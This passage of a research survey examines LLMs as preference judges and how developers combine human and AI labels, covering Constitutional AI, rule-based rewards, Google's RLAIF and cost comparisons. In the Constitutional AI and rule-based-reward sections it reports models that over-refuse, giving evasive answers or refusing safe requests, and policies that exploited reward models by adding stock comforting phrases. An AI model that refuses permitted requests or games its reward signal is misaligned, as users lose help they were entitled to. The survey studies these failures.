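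The judge favoured the AI stories more on some criteria than on others. For creativity, its gap of 0.10 is no bigger than the people's gap of 0.11, and is statistically significant only because the judge gave almost every story a 5. For novelty and fluency, the judge's gaps are three to five times the people's. If every AI story gets a 5 for creativity, the scores can't be used to rank one AI story above another, which is what preference data usually requires. On the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). The highest correlation was for elaboration, at 0.31.

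Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own writing, or that of closely related models, higher than it deserves. Their test can't isolate self-preference, because the AI stories came from five different models and a general preference for polished machine prose would produce the same scores. A judge may also rate its own text highly because the text is good, so researchers have to subtract the rating that people and other judges give the same text. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) for two models that had both written and scored answers to health questions, and found no self-preference.

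One explanation for self-preference is familiarity: a judge may favour text that it could easily have written. In the story study, the judge tended to give higher scores on all 11 qualities to stories it found more predictable. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) counts against a simple version of this explanation. The later stages of training made models' own stories more predictable, but barely increased the models' preference for predictable stories when judging.

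Preference leakage is harder to notice than a model favoring its own output. Developers often train a new model on text written by a stronger one, and the new model picks up the stronger model's writing patterns. If the stronger model or a closely related one then acts as the judge, it may favor responses with those patterns. Hiding which model wrote each response doesn't prevent this. A rule against models judging their own output doesn't either, because the judge didn't write any of the responses.

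Suppose a developer trains one model on text from GPT and another on text from Claude. If a GPT judge prefers the first and a Claude judge prefers the second, their preferences may reflect similarity to their own text more than quality. Human annotators have no such connection to either model, so their labels can help determine which one writes better.

### When judges agree with one another

A single judge may be biased, so developers often use a panel and treat agreement as a sign that the labels are sound. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer on task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The researchers class task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can check, as objective. They class the other two as subjective,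 although a rater can often also check whether an answer invents facts.

They used four measures:

- **Spread** compares how widely a judge's scores vary with how widely a person's do. On these answers the judges used about 70% to 80% of the human spread.
- **Effective rank** counts the independent patterns in a judge's scores. A judge that gives each answer the same score on every criterion has a rank of 1.
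- **Angle** expresses correlation as a direction. Scores that rise and fall together perfectly are 0° apart, unrelated scores are 90° apart, and a correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60°.
- **The agreement triple** gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
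| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. They seem to share a standard that differs from people's, which the first column alone does not show.

Adding judges to a panel helps only up to a point, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. The next table shows the correlation between a panel's average and the average of two people. The first three columns are correlations converted from Mukherjee and colleagues' angles. The last column is an estimate from the standard formula for averaging equally reliable raters.

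| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One person | Five people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

On both subjective criteria, five language-model judges do worse than one person, though only slightly worse for hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues project that no number of similar judges would match one person. On task quality, two judges are enough to match one person, but five people would still do better than five judges.

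The gap was larger when judges chose between two answers, as annotators of preference data do. On 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the kappa score for agreement was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The human labels came from 15 annotators, but the records don't show who gave which label, so agreement among the annotators can't be measured. Disagreement among them may explain part of the gap.

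Training on human labels made three open models use a wider range of scores, but had little effect on which answers they scored higher. The best judge on the health answers was a trained model that was shown some human-rated examples while it worked. Its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with people's, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5.

Recent model judges also agree closely about creative text. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had an average kappa of 0.72 with other judges on novelty and 0.61 on quality, but warns that agreement measures consistency, not correctness.

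Agreement among model judges still carries some information. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, a study of grammar correction, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 choose the better of two corrections of a sentence. Four people then compared 50 pairs on which the models were unanimous and 50 on which they split two to one. At least three of the four people agreed on 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split pairs. The models' majority label matched the people's choice on 24 of those 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and 11 of those 19 split pairs (57.9%).

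With so few cases, the difference between 77.4% and 57.9% could easily be due to chance. The difference in how often people reached a consensus is more reliable, and suggests that judges are unanimous on pairs that people also find clear. But only 24 of the 50 unanimous labels matched a human consensus.

Unanimity also helped with some questions but not others. On a separate set of sentences, unanimous labels matched people's overall preference 83.1% of the time, but matched their judgment of which correction better preserved the original meaning only 56.1% of the time. Unanimous labels can therefore be better than split ones on average and still be unreliable when the judges share a standard that people don't.

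### The same observations, different priorities

Annotators can disagree about which response is better even when they notice the same things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. After leaving out two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, they found that judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes.

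In one case, the judges split 11 to 8 over two answers about working out at home. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful. They disagreed about which quality mattered more. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on 57.6% of the overall choices and 92.8% of the attributes. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the figures may not be typical. The judges also agreed much less on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

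This suggests that an LLM judge could describe the two responses while human labels determine how much each attribute counts. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' descriptions unchanged and fitted a weight for each attribute to each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 256 labels from each dataset, the four judges they tested gained between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The experiment shows that a judge's verdicts can be adjusted to match a given set of priorities, but these weren't necessarily human priorities, because some of the reference labels came from AI.

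### What human labels are for

Whether an LLM judge can replace people also depends on the reason for asking them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons.

Designers may use annotators to apply their own judgement to cases they have no time to consider. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. If this is the aim, replacing people with a language model is easy to justify, because the designers can label a sample themselves and use whichever annotator, human or model, matches it best. Low agreement between a language-model annotator and the public is no objection, because the designers never meant to measure public opinion.

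Annotators may instead provide evidence. In 2022, Anthropic let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks. If the question is factual, an accurate model judge provides evidence as good as an accurate person's, and the main worry is that several model judges will make the same mistakes.

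A judge used to measure what a community thinks has to predict its members' answers, and only new answers from those members can test whether it does. By this standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments are fair evidence of what Reddit readers like, but those of the judges in Mukherjee and colleagues' study are weak evidence of what the study's raters thought about hallucinations or good language.

Finally, annotators may have authority, meaning that their choices count because of who they are, much as a jury's verdict binds people who would have decided otherwise. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. An LLM judge cannot meet the first condition, however accurately it predicts people's choices. People could keep their authority and still leave the labelling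 to a model if a representative group wrote the principles that the model applies.

One objection is that paid annotators work for the developer and so have no authority over it. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then accept their decisions. But a developer that removes annotators who disagree with its own labels can't present the results as the public's choice. Coyne warns that this would appear to shift responsibility for a model's behaviour onto the annotators when the developer still controls it.

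### Whose preferences a panel represents

Human labels reflect the particular people who give them. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so LitBench records what those readers enjoy. Four evaluators scored all the English texts in WritingPreferenceBench, which is too few to represent everyone who reads English, however skilled they are.

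Whether this matters again depends on what the labels are for. A developer that wants the labels to extend its own judgement does not need a representative panel. One that wants to know what the public thinks needs a panel whose make-up matches the population. Coyne argues that a developer trying to discover how a response might harm people needs a diverse panel rather than a proportional one, because the people at risk may notice harms that others miss.

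Even a representative group of annotators can lose a minority's views when the developer combines their labels by majority vote. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and 20%, who share a culture or a religion, prefer the other. About half of randomly chosen panels of three will include nobody from the minority, and the minority's choice will win in about 10% of panels. With panels of nine, it will win in about 2%. Larger panels make the majority label more reliable, but they also remove more of the minority's preference from the data, unless the developer keeps the individual labels or gives the smaller group extra weight.

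## Constitutional AI: people label helpfulness, a model labels harmlessness

A developer can have people answer one kind of question in a dataset and an LLM judge answer another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided an early preference dataset this way by criterion, as described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). People chose the more helpful of two responses, and a language model chose the less harmful one.

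The largest model in the paper had 52 billion parameters and was far weaker than current ones, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model judge would do today. The paper matters more for introducing the method, RLAIF.

### From a written principle to a label

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only on human helpfulness labels. It would help with almost anything. When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app. The researchers then assembled 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest.

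In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. The researchers showed it an answer, asked it to point out anything harmful, and asked for a new version. They repeated this four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In the wifi case, the model wrote that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its second answer advised against doing so. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

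The second stage produced the preference pairs. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate LLM judge read the conversation, the two answers and one principle drawn from a second list of 16. Under one principle, the judge had to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. Others concerned racism, illegal activity or suitability for children, and under another the judge had to decide which answer sounded more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi.

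The judge's label was a probability that one answer was better than the other. Suppose the judge gives a 56% chance to "A" as its next word and 24% to "B". Dividing 56 by 80, the total for the two letters, gives a soft label of 70% for answer A.

A soft label limits how far apart training pushes the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85, and once the scores are that far apart, training on the pair no longer changes them. A hard label, which records only that A is better, would keep widening the gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely to be better were better about 70% of the time.

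### One preference model from two sources

The final dataset combined 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness with 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. The researchers trained a single reward model on all the comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

No pair had a label from both a person and the model. The helpfulness pairs came from conversations in which people wanted help, and the harmlessness pairs came from prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. Nobody therefore had to do the hard part of routing, which is deciding whether to trust the person or the model when they disagree. Pooling human and model labels for a single task is a different problem, and pooling did not help when Google tried it.

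The division was not strict, because the judge also had to favour the more helpful answer under three of its 16 principles. Neither the people nor the model had to judge directly how much helpfulness is worth giving up for safety. That balance depended on the mix of pairs and the researchers' wording of the principles.

### Results against human labels for both

For comparison, Bai and colleagues trained another model on human labels for both criteria. Crowd workers then chatted with two models at a time and chose between their answers at every step, making 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

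The model trained with AI harmlessness labels was significantly more harmless than the one trained with human labels, and it was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. It also almost never gave an evasive answer. When a user asked for the best career path for a woman, the model trained with human labels apologised and said it was unable to respond. The model trained with AI labels suggested any career she was passionate about, including those in traditionally male-dominated fields.

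The human and AI annotators had different instructions, so this was not a like-for-like comparison. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it did not tell workers to mark down evasive answers, whereas some of the AI judge's principles warned against preachy or overreacting ones. For the final comparison, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore evaluated by a standard that its annotators had never been given. People working from the new instructions might have produced labels as good as the judge's, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

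The researchers tested the judge more directly on 438 pairs they had written and labelled themselves. Its accuracy approached that of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that a judge with more than 52 billion parameters would match the reward model.

### Reasoning before judging, and training for too long

Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering made it significantly more accurate on these 438 pairs. Averaging over five separate rounds of reasoning improved accuracy a little more. Step-by-step judging made the finished model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

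Reasoning also made the soft labels overconfident. The judge had usually chosen an answer by the end of its reasoning, so it gave that answer a probability close to 100% even in doubtful cases. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited every probability to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

The narrower range keeps the judge's choice but discards nearly all the information about its confidence, so clear and doubtful cases get almost the same label. The more accurate judge's labels were therefore less useful for telling which ones to trust, a drawback for any method that relies on a judge's confidence.

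Training for too long made some models overly harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, while others added stock phrases of comfort to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

The reward model had evidently learned to associate warm language with harmless answers, and further training exploited this association. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using the same one for every label. They judged these improvements by reading samples and did not measure them.

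### Why harmlessness was the part to automate

Harmlessness suited an LLM judge partly because developers can write down much of what they mean by it. A rule against helping with theft covers thousands of prompts. Helpfulness depends more on what the particular user wanted, which a person in the conversation can recognise more easily than a researcher can specify beforehand.

Human harmlessness labels had also taught Anthropic's earlier model to avoid difficult subjects. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. If answers are compared only on harmlessness, a refusal is a safe choice because an answer with no content can't do much harm.

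The instructions were more at fault than the annotators, and better instructions could have corrected the problem. But people would then have had to provide new labels, whereas a developer can change a principle and have the judge relabel all 182,831 pairs. Making such changes faster was one of the paper's stated aims.

Another advantage is that fewer people have to read disturbing text. The method might one day spare people what Bai and colleagues call the "rather unsavory work" of tricking models into harmful answers, but in this project people had written 42,496 of the prompts, and crowd workers still tested the finished models for harmful behaviour.

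### Where the human choices went

The 182,831 AI labels all rest on one model's reading of 16 short principles, which a few researchers chose in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, so the labels are not independent pieces of evidence about harm. Human choices still shape this half of the data, but they are harder to find there. Bai and colleagues accept that such automation may obscure how decisions are made, and they warn that it could lead developers to release systems that people have not observed closely enough.

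A crowd worker's odd idea of harm affects only the labels that worker supplied. When a model labels each comparison using one of 16 principles drawn at random, a badly worded principle affects about 11,400 labels, all in the same direction. A bias in the model can affect every harmlessness label.

In reply, Bai and colleagues point out that human labels are not transparent either. Tens of thousands of labels reflect some set of values, but nobody can read them all and summarise those values. The constitution is 16 sentences long, so anyone can read it, object to one sentence and propose another. The paper printed the full list, and Bai and colleagues wanted a wider group of people to rewrite it, which would also affect whether the labels have any public authority.

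This reply is convincing about the list but less so about the labels. If a principle is to choose the "less harmful" answer, the judge still has to decide what counts as harm, and readers can't tell from the principle how it decided. Having the model write out its reasoning only partly solves this. In the first stage, the model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were still less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. Evidently the stated reasons did not always produce the improvement, so developers who want to know how a principle works in practice also have to check a sample of the labels.

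### Narrower rules and other ways to divide the work

OpenAI took up the problem of vague principles two years later. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced broad questions about harm with narrow, factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response apologises, refuses, or criticises the user for asking. They labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the judge's instructions. The largest judge answered 93.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

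The two sources also meet at a different point. In Constitutional AI, human and AI labels go into one dataset, and a reward model learns from both. Mu and colleagues trained the reward model on human helpfulness labels alone, then added the judge's contribution to its score during reinforcement learning:

total reward = human-trained helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability that each statement is true)

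Suppose the statement "the response is judgmental" has a weight of −2. If the judge gives it a 90% probability of being true, the response loses 1.8 points. A program sets the weights so that the total scores rank sample responses in the order the safety policy requires.

Researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written which response, then compared three models:

| Source of safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
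|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and treats them as equally important, but a developer might care more about one than the other. On this set of prompts, switching from human labels to rules prevented three to four needless refusals for every additional unsafe response. Someone who considers an unsafe response ten times as bad as a needless refusal should therefore prefer the model with human labels.

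The way OpenAI had collected the human labels again caused problems. In the first attempt, the trained model refused every safe request in the test. Annotators had rated four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model had few examples of wrong refusals. This affected the trained model even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The table shows results from a second attempt, for which the researchers added bad refusals by hand. Mu and colleagues expect their method to work less well for tasks such as essay writing, where the rules are hard to state, and suggest using human labels there.

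The labeling work can also be divided by type of prompt. In *HRLAIF*, a Tencent study, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as the judge and found that it could compare answers to open questions reasonably well, but not answers to problems with a definite solution. On multiple-choice questions it was right on 48% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

For multiple-choice and maths problems, the researchers therefore gave the judge a reference answer, taken from an existing dataset or written by a person. The judge first checked which responses had the right final answer. Correct responses beat wrong ones, and the judge compared reasoning only among the correct ones. Wrong responses tied with each other. Accuracy rose to 82% on multiple choice and from 56% to 80% on maths. Chen and colleagues saw a similar gain with long answers.

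The improved labels also changed the finished model. Human evaluators were satisfied with 62.9% of the original model's answers. After training on the judge's unaided labels, the figure fell to 58.3%, even though evaluators preferred the new answers to the old ones in a direct comparison. The new answers were more detailed and better presented, but more of them contained errors. Training on the improved labels raised satisfaction to 65.0%. The test had only 240 prompts, so the gain over the original model is five answers and could be due to chance.

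### What the labs say about current practice

Anthropic still uses both people and models to compare responses. In the system card published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic states that it pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection produces the human labels in a preference dataset.

*Claude's new constitution*, an Anthropic post about the document that now sets out how Claude should behave, says that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data. These include "rankings of possible responses", which can go into training later models. This is AI feedback under written principles, as in 2022, but a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude has replaced the 16 short instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026)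 says that the constitution plays "a crucial role" in training.

Anthropic has not made public how it combines human and model feedback. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not identify who labelled it. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had "substantial post-training" aimed at the constitution's values, but does not say how much of the feedback came from people. Neither description specifies whether people still judge helpfulness while a model judges harm.

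Preference labels may also matter less than they used to. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment research blog describes aligning Claude with synthetic documents about the constitution, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. Most of its experiments used older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the post may not describe how Anthropic trains its newest models.

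OpenAI's April 2026 system card for *GPT-5.5* describes training in more general terms. The training data includes material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", and the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, according to the card. It does not specify whether human trainers write answers, compare them or do both, or whether LLM judges also supply preference labels.

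Neither company reports comparing its current mixture with human labels alone or AI labels alone. The labs may still use human annotators because people add something the AI judges miss, but they could equally need people to check the judges or test finished models.

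## Google's comparison of human and AI feedback: adding one to the other

In Constitutional AI, people labeled helpfulness and a model labeled harmlessness, so the paper couldn't show what happens when both label the same thing. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this a year later in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained models on human labels and on AI labels for the same tasks, then combined both kinds of label in one dataset.

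The study's judge was PaLM 2, a 2023 model far weaker than today's. The study is now mostly of historical interest, but people still cite its main result. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost.

### How PaLM 2 labelled the pairs

The pairs came from datasets that already had human labels. For summarization, Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's roughly 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue, they used two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, each with more than 40,000 training examples.

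The researchers gave PaLM 2 the instructions, the post and each pair of summaries, and had it generate an explanation of which summary was better. They then added this explanation to the prompt and, as in Constitutional AI, took a soft label from the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next word.

PaLM 2's choices also depended on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped the two, the largest version chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it chose the first. The smallest version chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and in those cases it nearly always chose the second. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

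If the judge gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 60% chance when it comes second, the label is the average, 75% for A. If the two figures are 90% and 10%, the label is 50%. Averaging keeps the order of the summaries from affecting the label, but a 50% label doesn't show which summary is better.

PaLM 2's labels matched the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs. With the best prompts, they matched on 69.1% of pairs for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among OpenAI's annotators, but this favours PaLM 2 because they tested it on pairs where the annotators had been more confident than usual.

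Some common ways of improving a judge made this one worse. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt reduced its agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 separately written explanations reduced it to between 72.8% and 76.2%, whereas Bai and colleagues had found that averaging over five helped slightly.

### Results on the three tasks

For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same starting model, a small version of PaLM 2. For summaries and helpful dialogue, people ranked the responses from different models. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmful or harmless.

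| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses marked harmless | 76% | 88% |

Human and AI labels did equally well on the first two tasks. When people compared the trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. On harmlessness, AI labels did significantly better than human labels, and both improved on the starting model's score of 64%. But this score doesn't penalise needless refusals, so it cannot show whether the safer model was also useful.

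Much of the improvement in summaries came from length. The trained models' summaries averaged more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated how often people would have preferred them at equal length. The win rates fell to 61% for the model trained on human labels and 59% for the one trained on AI labels, so each model lost more than half of its lead. Training on either kind of label had made the summaries longer, so combining the two could not have corrected this.

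Agreement with human labels was a poor predictor of the finished model's quality. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on human labels predicted new human labels better than the one trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries), but it never produced a clearly better finished model. In another test, labels from the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet the resulting model still beat the starting model 68% of the time. With labels from the largest labeling model, the figure was 71%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

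Better labels did help in one direct test. The researchers trained one model using AI labels that agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs and another using labels that agreed on 78.0%. People preferred the second model 59% of the time. Its reward model was worse at predicting human labels, which again suggests that accuracy should be checked on the finished model.

### Training on both kinds of label

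For the mixing experiment, the starting model and the model trained on human labels wrote new summaries of randomly chosen Reddit posts. PaLM 2 supplied preferences, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets together, giving every label equal weight. The paper is unclear about whether PaLM 2 labelled only the new summaries or also pairs that people had already labelled.

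| Labels used | Preferred to the starting model's summaries | Estimate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 74% | 67% |
| Human and AI | 71% | 61% |

People chose the model trained on both human and AI labels over the one trained on human labels alone 48% of the time, or an estimated 46% for responses of equal length. Adding the AI labels brought no measurable improvement.

Lee and colleagues report that the difference between 71% and 74% is not statistically significant, so it is not reliable evidence of harm either. All the paper's experiments shared roughly 2,000 rated examples, so this one probably used a few hundred. With 500 independent comparisons for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.5 points, and the true effect of adding AI labels could be anywhere from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

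The equal-length estimate is unstable, although the six-point gap looks more serious. For training on human labels alone, the estimate was 61% in the main experiment and 67% in this one. That difference is as large as the apparent drop from adding AI labels.

Lee and colleagues proposed two other ways to combine human and AI feedback. A developer could first train a model on AI feedback, then collect human preferences on its responses and use them to refine it. People would then spend their time on the better responses the model had already learned to write. Alternatively, a developer could collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels cost little.

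The second idea has a risk, whoever supplies the labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, kept 1,250 human-labelled pairs and gradually added pairs of declining quality. Results got worse as these pairs accumulated, even when humans had labelled all the data.

### Why the extra labels may not have helped

The experiment did not test why mixing failed to help. The human labels may already have taught the reward model most of what it could learn from this kind of data. Other possible explanations depend on the kinds of mistakes each source makes. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human preference data as having high noise and low bias, and AI preference data as having low noise and high bias.

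A large number of biased labels can outweigh a smaller number of accurate ones. Suppose that on one kind of pair the longer summary is worse. People label 1,000 such pairs and choose the better summary 80% of the time, while the language-model judge chooses it 30% of the time. If the reward model has no information about who supplied each label, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the gap between the two summaries' scores from the combined human and AI votes.

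| AI labels added | Votes for the better summary | Votes for the longer summary | Score gap in favour of the better summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,300 | −0.30 |

With equal numbers of human and AI labels, the reward model still scores the better summary slightly higher. With more than 1.5 AI labels for every human one, it scores the worse summary higher. Random errors would do less damage. If the judge chose the better summary 60% of the time, 3,000 of its labels would reduce the gap in scores to 0.62, but adding more would never reverse it.

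A judge could have this bias on a minority of pairs and still agree with people on most of the dataset. But the bias probably does not explain much of Google's result, because people liked the model trained on AI labels alone as much as the one trained on human labels.

Redundancy is a more plausible explanation. Suppose a person and a judge label the same pairs and each is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and the label they agree on is right 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 81% of pairs, and the shared label is right only 81% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and the shared label is right 75% of the time, the same as either label alone.

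Even with independent errors, the second label only shows which pairs are doubtful, and putting both labels into the dataset leaves those disagreements unresolved.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's prices in 2023 and covers reading each pair in both orders. The human figure is based on the price of Google's annotation service for reading 304 words. It excludes the cost of training the annotators, collecting several labels per pair and hiring experts.

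AI labels have since become much cheaper. According to Lambert's textbook, a human preference label costs about $1, though some projects pay more than $10 per prompt, and an AI label costs under $0.01. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $0.083 for a crowd worker's label and $0.001 for one from GPT-5.2. The annotators in that study looked for hate speech in short TikTok comments, which takes much less time than comparing two responses.

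The table also includes the cost of labelling Google's summary pairs at the November 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* list. The expert figure is only an illustration, based on someone who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each pair.

| Annotator and task | Cost per label | Labels for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, preference pair (illustration) | $10 | 100 |
| Person, preference pair (2026) | about $1 | about 1,000 |
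| Person, summary pair (2023) | $0.67 | 1,500 |
| Crowd worker, short comment (2026) | $0.083 | 12,000 |
| GPT-4, summary pair (2023) | $0.06 | 17,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, summary pair (2026) | $0.023 | 44,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, summary pair (2026) | $0.0045 | 220,000 |
| GPT-5.2, short comment (2026) | $0.001 | about 1 million |

The figures for the newer models assume the judge writes only 61 tokens per reading, as PaLM 2 did. If GPT-6.1 Sol wrote another 1,000 tokens of reasoning per reading, its cost would rise from $0.0045 to about $0.025. The cost of a human label depends mostly on reading time. At the crowd workers' wage of about $12 an hour, $0.083 pays for 25 seconds of work.

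These prices make unweighted mixing riskier. In 2023, $1,000 split equally between the two sources would have bought about 750 human labels and 8,300 AI labels, so people would have supplied 8% of the dataset. With human labels at $1 and GPT-6.1 Sol labels at $0.0045, they would supply less than 0.5%. Any bias in the AI labels would then easily outweigh the human labels, unless the developer weighted the human labels more heavily or used a statistical correction, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) found to work better than a simple mixture.

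A developer could also spend the money on labels from many different LLM judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) took three sets of questions about how sentences relate to one another, each answered by a large group of people, and measured how closely the answers of 32 judges matched the proportions of people choosing each answer. The whole panel did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people, and the researchers project that adding more judges of the same kind would never take it past about four.

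People's errors overlap too, but less. Kohli used questions from the same three collections and found that nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people.

At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, 32 labels for a summary pair would cost about 15 cents, compared with $2 to $4 for two to four human labels. If the result for sentence questions also holds for preference pairs, the panel is a bargain for a developer who needs only a rough idea of what people prefer, but spending more on it would not give the precision of ten human labels per pair.

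## Fact checking at Google DeepMind: people take the cases the model is unsure of

Google's mixed dataset gave every label equal weight, regardless of source. Routing instead chooses one source for each item. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a simple version in which an AI rater labelled everything and people replaced its labels only where it was unsure. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

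The labels in the study, published in October 2025, record whether a sentence is true, not which of two responses is better. Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk from an earlier stage of the project, that the team chose fact-checking partly because its right answers are arguably more objective than judgments of preference or quality. For the method to work on preference pairs, the pairs would need right answers, an LLM judge would have to be less confident on the pairs it gets wrong, and people would have to be more accurate than the judge on those pairs.

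### How the AI and the people checked a sentence

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. If any of the three thought there was nothing to check, the researchers dropped the sentence.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence and judges each claim. It rates the sentence accurate only if it finds every claim accurate. One example sentence says that strawberries provide a significant share of the vitamin C a person needs each day. The AI found that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg and that adults need 40 mg a day, so it accepted the sentence.

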